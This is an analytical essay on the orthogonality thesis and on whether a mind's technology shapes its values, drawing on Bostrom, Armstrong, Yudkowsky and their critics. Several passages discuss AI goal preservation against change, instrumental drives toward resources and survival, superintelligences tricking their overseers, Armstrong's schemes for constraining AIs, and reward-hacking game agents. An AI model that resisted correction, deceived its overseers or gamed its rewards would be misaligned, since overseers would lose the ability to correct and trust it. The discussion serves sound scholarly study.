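# Would the values of an advanced intelligence be shaped by its underlying technology? The orthogonality thesis, its critics and the analogy with human civilisations

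## The question, and what "underlying technology" can mean

Human societies that live by different technologies have tended to hold different values. For most of the last ten thousand years, most people lived by farming, and most of them accepted that lords ranked above peasants, masters above slaves and husbands above wives. People in industrial societies now largely reject these ranks. Some historians think that technology explains the difference. If it does, a mind that rests on some other technology, such as an artificial intelligence or an intelligent alien, might have different values for the same kind of reason. The rival idea is that such a mind could want anything, whatever it ran on and however capable it became.

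The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, illustrates the human contrast with an encounter in the Greek village of Assiros in 1982. An old man rode past on a donkey while an old woman walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. A student from Morris's excavation asked the man why his wife was not riding, and he replied that she didn't have a donkey. Morris allows that the man may have been joking, but his wife was still carrying the sack. Morris traces both the reply and his own surprise at it to how farming and industrial societies get their energy. The farmer ranked outcomes differently from the students, but nothing in the story suggests that he was less intelligent. The question about artificial and alien minds makes sense only if intelligence and the ranking of outcomes are separate in this way.

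### Intelligence, goals and values

Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whether those ends are good or bad. A driver who foresees a jam on the ring road and crosses town in half the usual time shows intelligence, whether the errand is a hospital visit or a burglary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word in roughly this way in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) because he wants to work out what different kinds of systems would do, and for that purpose their skill matters more than their wisdom.

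The definition leaves out much of what people admire as reason. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could still be an excellent planner, and so highly intelligent. Defining intelligence to include good judgment about which goals to pursue would settle much of the question in advance.

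A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, as a parent usually wants her child to be happy. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to reach another goal. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to do it for its own sake, but it averts trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else people want.

Values are the lasting preferences by which an agent or a society ranks outcomes. Someone who repeatedly turns down better-paid jobs to stay near ageing parents ranks family above income. For a single agent, final goals are the core of its values. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, similarly defines a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. He points out that a person can hold a value without acting on it, as when someone values the beauty of mathematics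 but has no wish to do any. The word is looser when applied to a society, because its members disagree, and its values are whatever most of them endorse and its institutions reward.

### Three senses of "underlying technology"

In *Determining technology*, Gregory Morgan Swer (2014) identifies at least four ways philosophers use the word "technology": to mean devices, large systems that include people as components, a body of knowledge, or a whole outlook on reality. For the present question, it is more useful to distinguish between the things that can lie underneath a mind or a society.

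"Underlying technology" can mean three things, which can vary independently. It can mean a mind's material and architecture, that is, what the mind is made of and how its parts connect. It can mean the process that produced the mind, such as natural selection, a programmer writing code, or training on data. It can also mean an economic base, the means by which a society gets its food, its energy and its work done.

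| Mind | Material and architecture | Process that produced it | Economic base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A farmer | Human brain | Evolution, then upbringing | Crops, animals and muscle |
| An office worker | Human brain | Evolution, then upbringing | Fossil fuels and machines |
| An evolved alien | Unknown, perhaps nothing like neurons | Evolution | Unknown |
| An emulated human brain | Computer chips running a model of the brain | Copying of an evolved and educated brain | An economy of copied workers |
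| A language model | Computer chips running an artificial neural network | Training, mostly on human writing | The industry that pays for it |

The difference between the senses is clearest for an emulated brain, which would be a computer model of one particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person does. Nobody has made one. If "technology" means the material, an emulation's values would not seem to depend on it, since the change from neurons to chips would leave the person's motives unchanged. If it means the process, the values would depend on it, because they would come from the evolved brain that served as the template. Bostrom thinks an emulation might inherit its template's motivations in this way, but warns that the copying, or later enhancement, could easily corrupt them.

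If "underlying technology" means the economic base, the answer is again yes, but this influence would move values away from present human ones. An employer could train one emulation for a job and copy it a million times, and the economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, expects the inhabitants of such an economy to "reject many of the values we hold dear". So an emulation could keep familiar desires from its human origin while developing unfamiliar attitudes from the way it earned its living.

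Bostrom's comparison of aliens with artificial minds also depends on the process that produced each mind, and not on what the alien's body is made of. He would not find it surprising if an intelligent alien had motives related to food, injury, predators or offspring, or if a member of a social species resented free-riders, because evolution tends to produce creatures with such concerns. An artificial mind need not care about any of them.

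The farmer and the office worker in the top two rows of the table differ only in the last column, the economic base. Bostrom remarks that the brains of Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, would look nearly identical, though he grants that small visible differences can matter a great deal to how a brain works. The same goes for the brains of people in different economies. Human history therefore offers evidence about what happens to values when the economic base changes while the material and the process that produces minds stay roughly fixed, but almost none about what changing either of those would do.

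Two related debates use similar language but concern different questions. One is about whether tools carry values. Miller argues that they do, citing city benches with high bars between the seats that keep homeless people from sleeping on them. Such a bench embodies somebody's preference, whereas the question here is about systems that might have preferences of their own. The other debate is about the values of societies that use AI. In *Axiological Futurism*, John Danaher adapts Morris's model by replacing energy with intelligence. He suggests that a society's values depend on whether it relies mainly on the problem-solving of individuals, groups or machines. Relying on machines could lead a society to value efficiency above all, even if the machines themselves had quite different goals or none.

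### The analogy with civilisations

The argument from human societies to other minds has four steps.

1. Technology has shaped the values of human societies.
2. It did so through some mechanism.
3. That mechanism also acts on artificial or alien minds.
4. So the values of artificial or alien minds will follow their technology.

The strength of the conclusion depends on how strongly "shaped" is meant in the first step. Technological determinism is the view that technology is the main force, or a main force, behind social change, and Swer separates two versions of it. In the strict version, the state of technology and the laws of nature together leave a society only one possible future. In the looser, more historical version, technology shapes and limits what a society can become. Swer thinks hardly anyone has ever held the strict version. Writers do sometimes sound as if they hold it. Morris,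 for example, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that for foragers who turn to farming "Hierarchy will become unavoidable". But even an unavoidable hierarchy leaves open who is at the top and what they believe. If technology only limits the values of societies, the most we could infer about other minds is that it limits their values too.

Reasoning from societies to minds is an argument from analogy, and philosophers have worked out in some detail when to trust such arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: if one thing resembles another in certain known respects and has some further feature, the other probably has that feature too. The conclusion is never certain, and counting resemblances is not enough to determine how well they support it, because many are irrelevant.

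Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets shows the trouble. Reid noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was not unreasonable to think them inhabited. The resemblances are real, but Reid had no account of how having a moon or turning on an axis brings about life, and he knew almost nothing about the conditions that do. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gives a more absurd case. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, obey the same logical rules, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments gather in groups because swans of the same colour do.

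Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed a stricter test. It lists the features of the two things in adjacent columns, with similar features in the same row. A good argument then also needs a causal connection in the first column, between the shared features and the one being inferred, and no compelling reason to deny a connection of the same kind in the second. The discovery that meperidine relieves pain fits this pattern well. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing compounds similar in chemical structure to morphine. One of them made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might relieve pain as well, and it did. Chemical structure can cause a drug's effects, so the similarity in structure gave his guess some support.

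Hesse's test may be too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that metal points would attract lightning. He based this on a dozen properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, without knowing what connected those properties. But his next sentence was "Let the experiment be made", and we cannot yet test predictions about superintelligent or alien minds by experiment.

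For civilisations, the test depends almost entirely on the third step. Human societies and artificial minds both use energy, handle information and can pursue aims over long periods. These surface similarities don't help unless whatever connected technology to values in human societies also operates in artificial minds, and that depends on what the connection was. In Danaher's summary of Morris, farmers wanted to hand property down through the family line, which led them to place a special value on women's sexual purity. That mechanism would not operate in a mind with no children and no estate. But if farming values spread because communities that held them outlasted those that did not, a similar process could occur in software. Selection of this kind needs only variants that persist or multiply at different rates and compete for something scarce, and software can meet those conditions as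 well as villages can. The analogy would then be much stronger for many competing systems, though still weak for a single system without rivals.

### Possible, likely and predictable

Much of the disagreement about artificial minds comes from confusing three claims. The first is that a pairing of mind and goal is possible, meaning that neither logic nor the requirements for being a mind rule it out. The second is that the pairing is likely, meaning that the ways in which people or nature actually produce minds would often result in it. The third is that technology makes the goal predictable, meaning that someone who knew what the mind ran on, or how it came about, could forecast what it would want better than someone who did not.

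Bostrom distinguishes what is possible from what is likely. He argues that almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is logically possible, but adds in a footnote that this does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. His claim that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would be easier to make than one with human-like values is about engineering and needs separate evidence.

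Writers on the future of human values have encountered the same gap. Danaher imagines a society that recognises only one good, the pleasure of scratching one's knees, and sets it aside as possible only in a thin sense. Jeroen Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, argues that a realistic possibility needs some positive support, such as a well-understood mechanism that could bring it about or a historical precedent, as well as not being ruled out by existing knowledge. The same standard suits artificial minds, but precedents for them are scarce, so the support has to come more from mechanisms.

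A mind's goals could be predictable without depending on its technology. If every sufficiently intelligent mind ended up wanting the same thing, its goal would be easy to forecast, but knowing its technology would not help, because the forecast would be the same for all of them. Bostrom points out that even if designers could install any goal they liked, one could still predict the agent's behaviour by finding out who was going to build it and what they wanted. But that prediction would be based on the designers' intentions, and two laboratories with identical chips and methods could produce minds with opposed goals. Technology helps predict goals only if goals differ between minds and those differences correlate with how the minds were made. An emulation that inherits human motives would be an example, if "technology" means the process by which a mind is made.

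Bostrom also describes a kind of forecast that an observer can make without knowing a mind's underlying technology or final goal. The idea, known as instrumental convergence, is that agents with many different final goals would have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. An observer can use it to predict some of what a mind will do in pursuit of its goal, but can learn very little from it about what the goal is.

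The fourth step of the civilisational analogy is a claim about predictability, so a coherent description of a brilliant machine that cares only about paperclips does not refute it. The description shows at most that such a machine is possible. Likewise, a thousand trained systems with recognisably human values would not show that a mind with inhuman values is impossible.

### The main positions

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis, such as Bostrom, hold that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Defenders of the convergence thesis expect highly intelligent agents to end up with one of a small set of final goals, often because they think such agents would discover moral truths and act on them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues against expecting this even under reasonably good conditions. According to the obliqueness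 thesis, beliefs and values do not separate cleanly, so goals neither vary freely with intelligence nor converge on one point, and the way a mind is built affects what it can want. Others expect competition to eliminate goals that handicap the minds that hold them. Beren Millidge considers this prospect in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, and asks how human values might survive among many rival AIs. Technological determinists such as Morris hold that a society's technology does much to determine its values. This is the first step of the analogy with human civilisations, though most of them make the claim only about human beings.

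## The view that any goal can go with any level of intelligence

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis and stated it in one sentence: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." According to the thesis, if all possible agents were plotted on a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, hardly any part of the graph would be empty. An agent that wanted only paperclips could be dim or brilliant, and another brilliant agent could want to cure malaria. The graph is a loose picture because, as the philosophers Müller and Cannon observed in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), it is doubtful that either intelligence or goals lie along a single line.

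Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent also has a goal only if that goal steers its decisions, which takes processing power. An agent that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, gave a longer defence in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He begins by admitting that the thesis is false if taken literally. One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to prove a theorem which, by construction, a more intelligent version of itself could not prove. Another is a goal so complicated that it would take five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to consult. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. These exclusions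 are narrow, and neither rules out the paperclip maximiser. He claims only that, for more or less any remaining goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal can exist, not that an agent could move freely from one goal to another.

### Beliefs, motives and good sense

An obvious objection is that what a very intelligent agent learned might change what it wanted. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone could not change what someone wants. The belief that it is raining makes someone take an umbrella only if she would rather stay dry. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every fact without acquiring a final goal from the facts.

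Many philosophers think Hume was wrong, so Bostrom offers three ways the thesis could hold even if he was. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do. Or an agent might be highly intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs. Or someone might build an alien system with nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires that still pursued a goal very effectively.

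*Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) points out that a convinced moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts to discover, will reject the first of these replies, because on that view moral beliefs are the ones most likely to prevail. The third is hard to assess, since it is unclear what would count as "corresponding to" a belief. The second is the hardest to defeat. Developers would presumably want an AI to have true beliefs, but Bostrom's argument requires only that an agent could be superb at getting what it wants while missing the truth in some areas. An AI that makes paperclips needs to know metallurgy, and probably enough psychology to predict what people will do, but it is much less clear that it needs to know what is right.

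Parfit's man, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, counts as intelligent on Bostrom's definition. If "intelligent" meant "sensible about what to want", he would not, and the thesis would be false merely by definition. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the practical point in *Orthogonality Thesis* that if a machine can build Dyson spheres (structures that surround a star to collect its light), refusing to call it intelligent does not make it less powerful.

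Parfit's example is less simple on a reading that the philosopher Sharon Street considers and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) takes up, in which the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he books an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he regrets it. His earlier self has to plot against his later self to make sure the operation goes ahead. Each could be an excellent planner, but they would spend much of their planning on thwarting each other. So some strange goals do have a practical disadvantage. A paperclip maximiser avoids this one because it wants the same thing every day.

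### Armstrong's first step: ideal agents

Armstrong argues in three steps, moving from agents that nobody could build to agents that people might build. He starts with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents AIXI as the most intelligent agent possible, by a measure of intelligence that comes from the same theory.

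In each cycle, AIXI acts and then receives an observation and a number called the reward. It does not know what kind of world it is in, so to choose each action it considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. It drops those that conflict with what it has seen so far and weights the rest by length, halving the weight for each extra bit. It then works out how much reward each possible plan would bring under each remaining program, averages the results by weight, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest average.

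The value of a plan π is a sum over times t and over the histories h that could have happened by then:

V(π) = Σₜ Σₕ γₜ · rₜ · ν(h | π)

Here rₜ is the reward at time t, γₜ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and ν(h | π) is the probability of the history h if the agent follows the plan π.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a small example of such a calculation. An agent has two possible actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 2, but each time there is an even chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. The agent discounts successive rewards, multiplying them by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always taking the risky one is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. If the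 risky reward rises from 2 to 4, always taking the risky action is worth 4/3, and the agent chooses that instead. It predicts and plans exactly as before, and only the rewards it is trying to maximise have changed.

Armstrong says we can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, and the rest of AIXI will work with whatever signal we give it. This is why AIXI looks like a clear case of orthogonality.

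But no computer could run AIXI, and the versions that a computer could run in principle would need enormous resources. AIXI's goals also concern only its inputs. Yudkowsky notes that AIXI-tl, a version with limits on computing time and program length, can pursue a reward signal, but that it would be hard to give it the goal of creating huge diamonds out in the world. Wyeth and Hutter loosen this restriction by letting the agent maximise any continuous utility function of its whole history of actions and perceptions. The continuity requirement excludes goals that depend only on the infinitely distant future, such as making a light flash infinitely often. But even the extended agent ranks histories of what it did and perceived, and it could perceive diamonds in a world that has none. Yudkowsky answers that the thesis requires only that each goal have at least one suitable design, not that every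 design suit every goal.

Armstrong then asks whether agents with arbitrary goals could run in the real universe. Suppose that something like AIXI, with its impossible resources, had to design a realistic agent to pursue some goal G. Although the designer could not exist, the agent it designed could. Anyone who thinks that no efficient agent could have goal G must therefore believe that even this designer would fail. They must also believe that a highly motivated human society with huge resources and a million years to work on the problem would fail, and that neither such a society nor any alien one could achieve G by its own efforts. Finally, they must believe that no reinforcement learning or evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent that pursued G. Armstrong finds all of this extraordinarily hard to accept.

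He admits that these beliefs all follow from the first one, that no efficient agent with goal G can exist, so they aren't separate evidence. The story about the ideal designer also doesn't prove that the designer would succeed. If efficient paperclip maximisers were impossible, the designer would search every option and still produce an inefficient one. The example of the human society is more persuasive, because we have a fair idea of what desperate people can do.

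### Armstrong's second step: systems about as capable as people

Armstrong defines a human-level AI as one that can do any task at least as well as an average person, including writing an ironic limerick or arguing about religion in politics. If such a system's goal sits in a separate utility function, people could obviously give it almost any goal by swapping that function for another. But Armstrong grants that neural networks, evolved programs and human beings have no such separate part, so he looks for arguments that would cover them as well.

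Armstrong starts with the range of goals that humans already have. There have been saints, serial killers, conceptual artists, foot-fetishists, and crowds who enjoyed watching torture. He thinks that if we could build human-level AI at all, we could build one with any goal that even one human has ever had, most directly by emulating that person's brain. We might then go further by rewarding the saint for ever more saintly behaviour, or by taking the mind of a devoted charity worker and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips", though he calls this last idea more speculative. We could also build an agent whose only aim was to frustrate another agent, even after that agent was dead.

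Armstrong's most general method relies on threats. Someone with a gun to her head will do almost anything, and she is no less intelligent for it. Armstrong proposes combining the victim and the gunman in one system. One part would be a capable problem-solver that valued its own survival, and the other would be a simple monitor that measured progress towards G and punished the problem-solver for falling short. The whole system would pursue G, as employees pursue their employer's aims because they are paid to.

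But such a system may not want G for its own sake. The problem-solver wants to survive, and if the monitor broke down it would presumably stop pursuing G. The same goes for a society that made paperclips only under threat of destruction. Armstrong can still say that both have the imposed goal because he uses a loose definition, on which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. He adds that a problem-solver at all like a human would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as hostages sometimes come to sympathise with their captors. That may be so, but it is a claim about minds like ours. On a stricter definition of a final goal, the example shows that intelligence can serve almost any end, but leaves open which ends an intelligent agent can have.

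### Armstrong's third step: superintelligences

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable to the objection that the process that produces a superintelligence, such as directed evolution or repeated self-improvement, might be unable to produce one with certain goals. He distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail. "Incompleteness" means that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. "Convergence" means that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals, where "small" means smaller than the present range of human motives. Incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis, although most of the debate is about convergence.

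Armstrong's main argument against convergence is that designers would guard against it. Someone building a superintelligence to achieve a particular goal has every reason to stop it from drifting towards another. If convergence is true, such designers must fail for the vast majority of goals, even when they know about the danger and do everything they can to avoid it. Armstrong argues that designers' mistakes would not explain convergence, because mistakes would scatter the resulting goals over a wider range, whereas convergence requires them to gather in a narrow one.

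He concedes that the argument is weaker against incompleteness, since it is more plausible that an advanced intelligence could not have certain goals. If a technology for building minds could not produce some goals, it would shape the values of those minds without making them all want the same thing.

The second argument concerns oracles, superintelligent systems that accurately answer questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. If we could build an oracle, we could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask it about the effects of each option and choose the one that best served G. The pair would behave like a superintelligence with goal G. So anyone who denies the thesis has to say that oracles are impossible. Armstrong finds this especially odd, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own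 actions, and the denier has to say that it would lose this ability if its goal changed.

The oracle argument depends on the assumption that the ability to predict can be separated from what the predictor wants. A critic could say that a mind becomes good at prediction partly by caring about some things more than others, and that nobody could build a superhuman predictor without such preferences. The critic would then need to explain why that predictor could not use its skill to answer other people's questions, as a weather forecaster can.

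Armstrong also suggests some tricks. A large committee of human-level AIs could check everything that a superintelligence did, though he admits that this fails if the superintelligence is clever enough to fool any committee. Or we could promise a benevolent AI a large reward for one day's work towards G, switch it off before paying, and use a fresh copy the next day. We could even give an AI goals in a fictional world that we controlled, and trade favours there for advice here. By the end he thinks that a denier must accept all of the following:

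- For some goals, a being that has the goal and can build superintelligences still cannot build one that shares the goal, even though such a superintelligence could exist.
- The goal cannot arise by accident either, and errors do not add much to the range of possible goals.
- Nobody can build an oracle or a general-purpose planner, or put a superintelligence's planning skill to other uses.
- A superintelligence can always trick its overseers, however careful they are.
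- We can write a program that does certain things if it will go on running afterwards, but not one that does the same things if we will then switch it off.
- Every AI comes to care about things in the real world for their own sake.
- Nobody will ever find a trick that constrains a superintelligence's goals.

This list is effective against the claim that a superintelligence *must* have certain goals, but it does little against the claim that most superintelligences *would* have them. Even if oracles were possible, overseers often succeeded and a determined villain could build a paperclip maximiser, nearly all the superintelligences that anyone actually built could still have similar goals.

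### Paperclips for pay

The worry about threats was that someone who pursues a goal under pressure may not want it for its own sake. A thought experiment by Yudkowsky is relevant here. Strange aliens arrive and credibly offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for plans that would produce many. We would remember to eat, and we would do scientific research if it led to better factories. Yudkowsky then asks us to imagine an agent that reasons the same way without being paid, because it wants paperclips.

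According to his weak form of the thesis, such an agent exists somewhere among all possible minds. His strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, and that it would be as easy or as hard to create as its goal is to pursue. Some goals, unlike making paperclips, are very hard to pursue. Even for a fortune, we could not control a cryptographic code computed from the quantum state of the entire universe, or make the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

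Yudkowsky describes one way that strong orthogonality could be false. Perhaps an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if it had a blind spot that stopped it from noticing how pointless they were, and the blind spot made it less intelligent. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would not need the blind spot, so it would do better. Yudkowsky does not expect this, because he thinks a paperclip maximiser only has to answer factual questions about what its actions will lead to and how many paperclips there will be, and never has to ask whether paperclips are worth having.

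The example of aliens paying people to make paperclips is good evidence that the skills needed don't depend on the motive. It is weaker evidence that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would keep that goal, because a person who works for pay already has an ordinary human reason to continue. Yudkowsky supports this second claim with mathematical designs for agents that can examine and rewrite themselves while keeping their goals, and that work with any utility function. In early 2017 the best of these needed computing time that grew roughly as a double exponential of the size of the statements they reasoned about. If a statement of size 5 took 2³² steps, or about four billion, one of size 6 would take 2⁶⁴, or about eighteen billion billion. Yudkowsky sees no reason why efficient versions should be possible for kind goals but not for paperclips. That is a reasonable expectation,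 but nobody has shown it for designs that could run in practice.

### Would an agent keep its goal?

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for what they call instrumental intelligence, skill at reaching a given goal. But they point out that people who expect AI to escape human control usually imagine a general intelligence like ours, only greater, and humans can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might conclude that this was a waste of a life, and they ask why a superintelligence couldn't do the same.

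The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a system *unable* to reflect on its goals would not count as superintelligent, since a superintelligence by definition far exceeds humans in virtually every domain. The dispute is about whether a superintelligence would have any motive to change its goals. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that it normally would not. A paperclip maximiser could think deeply about its goal, but it would judge any change by the number of paperclips that resulted, and giving up the goal would nearly always mean fewer.

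Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, set out the reasoning with an AI that is considering a switch from paperclips to thumbtacks. It has not switched yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and therefore favours paperclips. In Yudkowsky's version, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to murder people, because he does not want people to be murdered and can see what he would do after taking it.

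Dung considers the objection that humans seem to revise their final goals. He suggests that our true final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. This saves the argument but has a serious drawback, because it implies that most of what people call their values are not final goals. His other reply, that artificial minds may differ from us in this respect, is more modest and more convincing.

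*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, raises a more fundamental challenge. It argues that good planning means taking the necessary steps towards the goals you have. An agent that drops a goal on Monday and doesn't pursue it on Tuesday has not planned badly, because it no longer has that goal. A critic in the online discussion of the paper replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic thinks she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and decides not to press the button.

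Another commenter distinguishes two ways an agent might evaluate the future. Suppose a machine will run for ten days and can make either 100 paperclips or 200 thumbtacks a day. It wants paperclips on the first day and can switch to wanting thumbtacks that night. If it judges the whole future by its present goal, keeping that goal is worth 1,000 and switching is worth only 100. If it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, keeping its goal is still worth 1,000, but switching is worth 100 + 9 × 200 = 1,900. An agent of the second sort would want to switch to whatever goal was easiest to satisfy.

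So we cannot infer from an agent's intelligence alone that it will protect its goal. It must also judge the future by its present goals, as Gandhi does. This weakens the prediction that almost any superintelligence would protect its goal, but it barely affects the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that such agents be possible.

Even those agents may sometimes have reason to change. Bostrom mentions that an agent might adopt a new final goal to win others' trust, or drop part of its goal because storing it took more resources than it was worth. Miller and colleagues develop the point about trust. Suppose an AI promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, the AI gains nothing by giving her the reward. Alice foresees this, so she is mean, and both end up worse off. If the AI could visibly change its own goals so that it hated breaking promises, Alice would believe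 it, and it would do better even by the standard of its old goals. This works only if the AI cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of what it wants.

The authors conclude that the orthogonality thesis holds fully for an agent far more powerful than all others around it. They say it does not hold fully in every environment, because an agent's intelligence would affect which changes it made to its goals. Under extreme competition, they think, many agents might end up with nearly the same goals. They do not dispute that for almost any goal there is some environment in which a highly intelligent agent could keep it.

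### From "can exist" to "is likely"

The arguments for the orthogonality thesis are about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Which combinations actually occur also depends on what people choose to build. Even so, people often use these arguments to support two further claims: that there is a serious chance an actual AI will have goals harmful to humans, and that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated, so you can't infer anything about what an agent wants from how intelligent it is. The word "orthogonal" encourages the second reading, since some people use it to mean "uncorrelated".

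The second reading leads to an alarming conclusion about a superintelligence picked at random, but nobody will pick one that way. Goals compatible with human survival may make up a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so a random pick would almost certainly not have one. Yudkowsky's argument from the number of possible minds has the same limit. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds, and so an enormous number of chances for at least one of them to want paperclips. He grants that this argument would apply equally well to any other property of a mind. It doesn't show how often people would build minds with a given property.

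Intelligence and goals could be correlated in practice even if the thesis is true. Most developers want systems that people can live with, and if such systems are not much harder to build than others, most systems may be like that. The easiest route to high intelligence might be to copy human minds, and human motives might be copied too. Perhaps a mind cannot become very good at predicting social behaviour without some social feeling of its own. Any of these suggestions could be wrong, and other correlations would be less welcome. Bostrom himself remarks that simple goals would be easier to build into an AI than human-like ones. If he is right, that is a reason to expect more superintelligences with simple goals than a random draw of human motives would suggest.

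Armstrong is generally careful about this, but his weaker version of the thesis, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals, could easily be mistaken for a claim about probabilities. He says that the first AIs will come from particular teams using particular methods, and that these teams will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. He concludes that the relevance of the thesis for designers is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence does not guarantee good goals and that they will have to work to instil them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a similarly modest conclusion. Training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power, so we should not be extremely confident that it is safe before we have used it. This is a good reason for caution that does not depend on any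 estimate of how likely bad goals are.

### What technology could still decide

The orthogonality thesis claims that for every goal there is some design that could have it, which does not imply that every design could have any goal. If everyone on a planet built minds in the same way, those minds might be able to have only a few kinds of goal, and the thesis would still be true. AIXI-tl is a small example of an architecture that restricts goals, since it can have goals about its inputs but not easily about diamonds.

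Bostrom's forecasts from design and from inheritance are therefore compatible with his thesis, which allows some processes to be more likely than others to produce a given goal. The forecast from inheritance depends directly on the process that produces a mind. He thinks that some motives copied from a human brain into an emulation could survive even if the emulation later became superintelligent.

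Dung considers reinforcement learning, an existing method in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its developers specify. He observes that developers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward that does not come too rarely. Some game-playing systems move in circles endlessly because circling earns points. If the reward fixes the goal, these systems combine great skill with an absurd goal, as the thesis would lead us to expect. But Dung says it is an open question whether such varied rewards could also produce the ability to handle a broad range of complex real-world tasks. If only some rewards could, developers who wanted a generally capable system would have fewer goals to choose from.

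According to Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only some goals can remain stable in powerful AI systems that reflect on themselves, though he does not consider this the most likely outcome. For example, a system that retrains itself may be able to check its progress adequately only if its goal is a direct function of its sensor readings. The training method would then make goals about the outside world, including human welfare, harder to preserve.

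## The view that enough intelligence leads to moral truth

Limits like these come from how a mind is built. If there are moral truths, and intelligence leads to them, a different sort of limit would apply to every highly intelligent mind, whatever its technology. The argument has three steps.

1. There are moral facts, which hold whatever anyone thinks about them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would learn them.
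3. Learning them would move it to act on them.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström calls these claims moral realism, moral cognitivism and moral internalism, and their combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because the conclusion needs all three. Without internalism, a machine could fully understand why it is wrong to kill people for the iron in their blood and still do it.

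Häggström, at Armstrong's suggestion, pictures an agent's goal as a point that moves as the agent reflects. If the Tall Order holds, every path ends in the same place, so a mind's technology determines only where its path starts and perhaps how long it takes. If the orthogonality thesis holds, a path can end almost anywhere. There might also be a few end points, each reached from its own region of starting points. Technology could then matter a great deal, because it could determine which region a mind starts in.

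Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, who study what morality is, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41% towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

### Could a mind reason its way out of wanting paperclips?

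The blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends the argument in *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* (2023). He is about 85% confident in moral realism and close to 50% confident in the orthogonality thesis. He starts with Parfit's man, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. He argues that a fully rational person would start to care, because the day of the week has nothing to do with how bad a pain is. He thinks a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see this too, and would also see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

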